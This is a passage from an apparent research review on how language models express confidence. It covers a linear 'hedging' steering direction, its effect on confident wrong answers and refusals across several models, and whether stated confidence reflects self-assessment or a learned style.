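Zhao and colleagues also found that these components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct. They suggest the components may impose high confidence by default. That would explain why so many chat models give the same few high numbers.

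### A direction for hedging

A separate internal feature seems to control how much a model hedges. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states for questions that led to very uncertain-sounding answers and questions that led to certain-sounding ones. They used the difference as a direction in the model's hidden states. Adding it made answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on Natural Questions and PopQA.

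Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs expressed uncertainty. Their steering experiments show that one direction is enough to change it, but don't rule out that others matter too. The direction may also combine hedging with refusal, because the language model that scored the answers rated "I don't know" as highly uncertain.

They used the direction to bring the uncertainty in the model's wording closer to its semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. When an answer looked likely to be wrong and sounded more certain than the samples warranted, they added the direction in proportion to the gap. The table gives averages over the three datasets before and after this change. A "confident wrong answer" is neither correct nor clearly hedged.

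| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals | Correlation between hedging and semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

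Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, relative to the original rate, while correct answers fell by only one or two percentage points. But much of the improvement came from refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. Of that drop, 6.7 points came from the model refusing more often and so giving fewer wrong answers of any kind, and the other 3.4 came from the model hedging wrong answers it still gave.

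A random direction also helped somewhat. On Natural Questions, it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the hedging direction reduced them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, the random direction reduced them from 23.3% to 20.1%, which was most of the hedging direction's reduction to 19.0%.

The original correlations varied widely between datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, although both contain short factual questions. Part of this difference comes from how the measure handles refusals. A model that says "I don't know" in every sample has low semantic entropy because the samples agree, but it sounds very uncertain. Llama refused 43% of PopQA questions, so an appropriate refusal often counted as a mismatch.

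### What confidence training could change

Confidence training could connect a model's stated confidence to information the model already has about its accuracy. It could also lower the model's default confidence, or teach it to recognise types of question. All three would reduce ECE on the training questions, but lowering the default confidence could not explain why AUROC also rose in several training experiments.

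Ordinary chat training seems to preserve some of the internal mechanism that sets stated confidence. Miao and Ungar took confidence directions from pretrained models and used them to steer the chat versions. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, steering moved average stated confidence from 88% to between 39% and 99%. This shows that the chat model still uses a similar direction to set its stated confidence, but not that its stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

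Lin and colleagues thought that their confidence-trained GPT-3 used features it had acquired before fine-tuning. This is plausible, because Miao and Ungar found that a pretrained model already contained information about accuracy. But that finding doesn't show that GPT-3 used such information, and a feature that indicates how difficult a question is would be enough to explain much of GPT-3's performance.

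Steering could test this more directly. Researchers would find the accuracy direction in a model before confidence training, then steer along it before and after that training. If training connects the stated number to that information, steering should change the number more afterwards. Repeating the test on an unfamiliar topic would show whether the connection holds there too. Researchers would also need to probe the hidden state after the answer, to separate a judgement of the answer from an estimate of the question's difficulty.

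### Self-assessment or learned style

These experiments could mean either that a model's stated confidence reflects a real assessment of its answer, or that the model has learned to sound sure or unsure depending on cues in the text.

Self-assessment best explains why confidence forms just after the answer, why it contains information that token probabilities lack, and why changing it affects whether the model abstains. If confidence were only a style the model applied when asked for a number, it would not need to affect whether the model later abstains. But the model could still base its self-assessment on poor evidence, such as whether a name looks familiar.

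The view that stated confidence is a learned style better explains why researchers can adjust hedging without changing what the model knows, and why the same components raise confidence whether or not an answer is correct. It also fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that training a model to rate its answers did not help it compare two questions.

The two readings are compatible if they describe different stages. A model could form a rough judgement of its answer and then convert it into a number or hedge using habits learned in training. This would explain why a model's ranking of its answers can carry over to a new topic better than its numbers do, and how an instruction could make a model sound more certain without changing its judgement. None of these experiments tests the whole account in one model.

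These experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Most of the models whose hidden states the researchers changed have between 3 and 31 billion parameters, and most of the answers were short. A short answer gives the model one thing to judge and an obvious place to store the result. A single signal at the end of a long answer could not set a separate hedge for each of its many claims.
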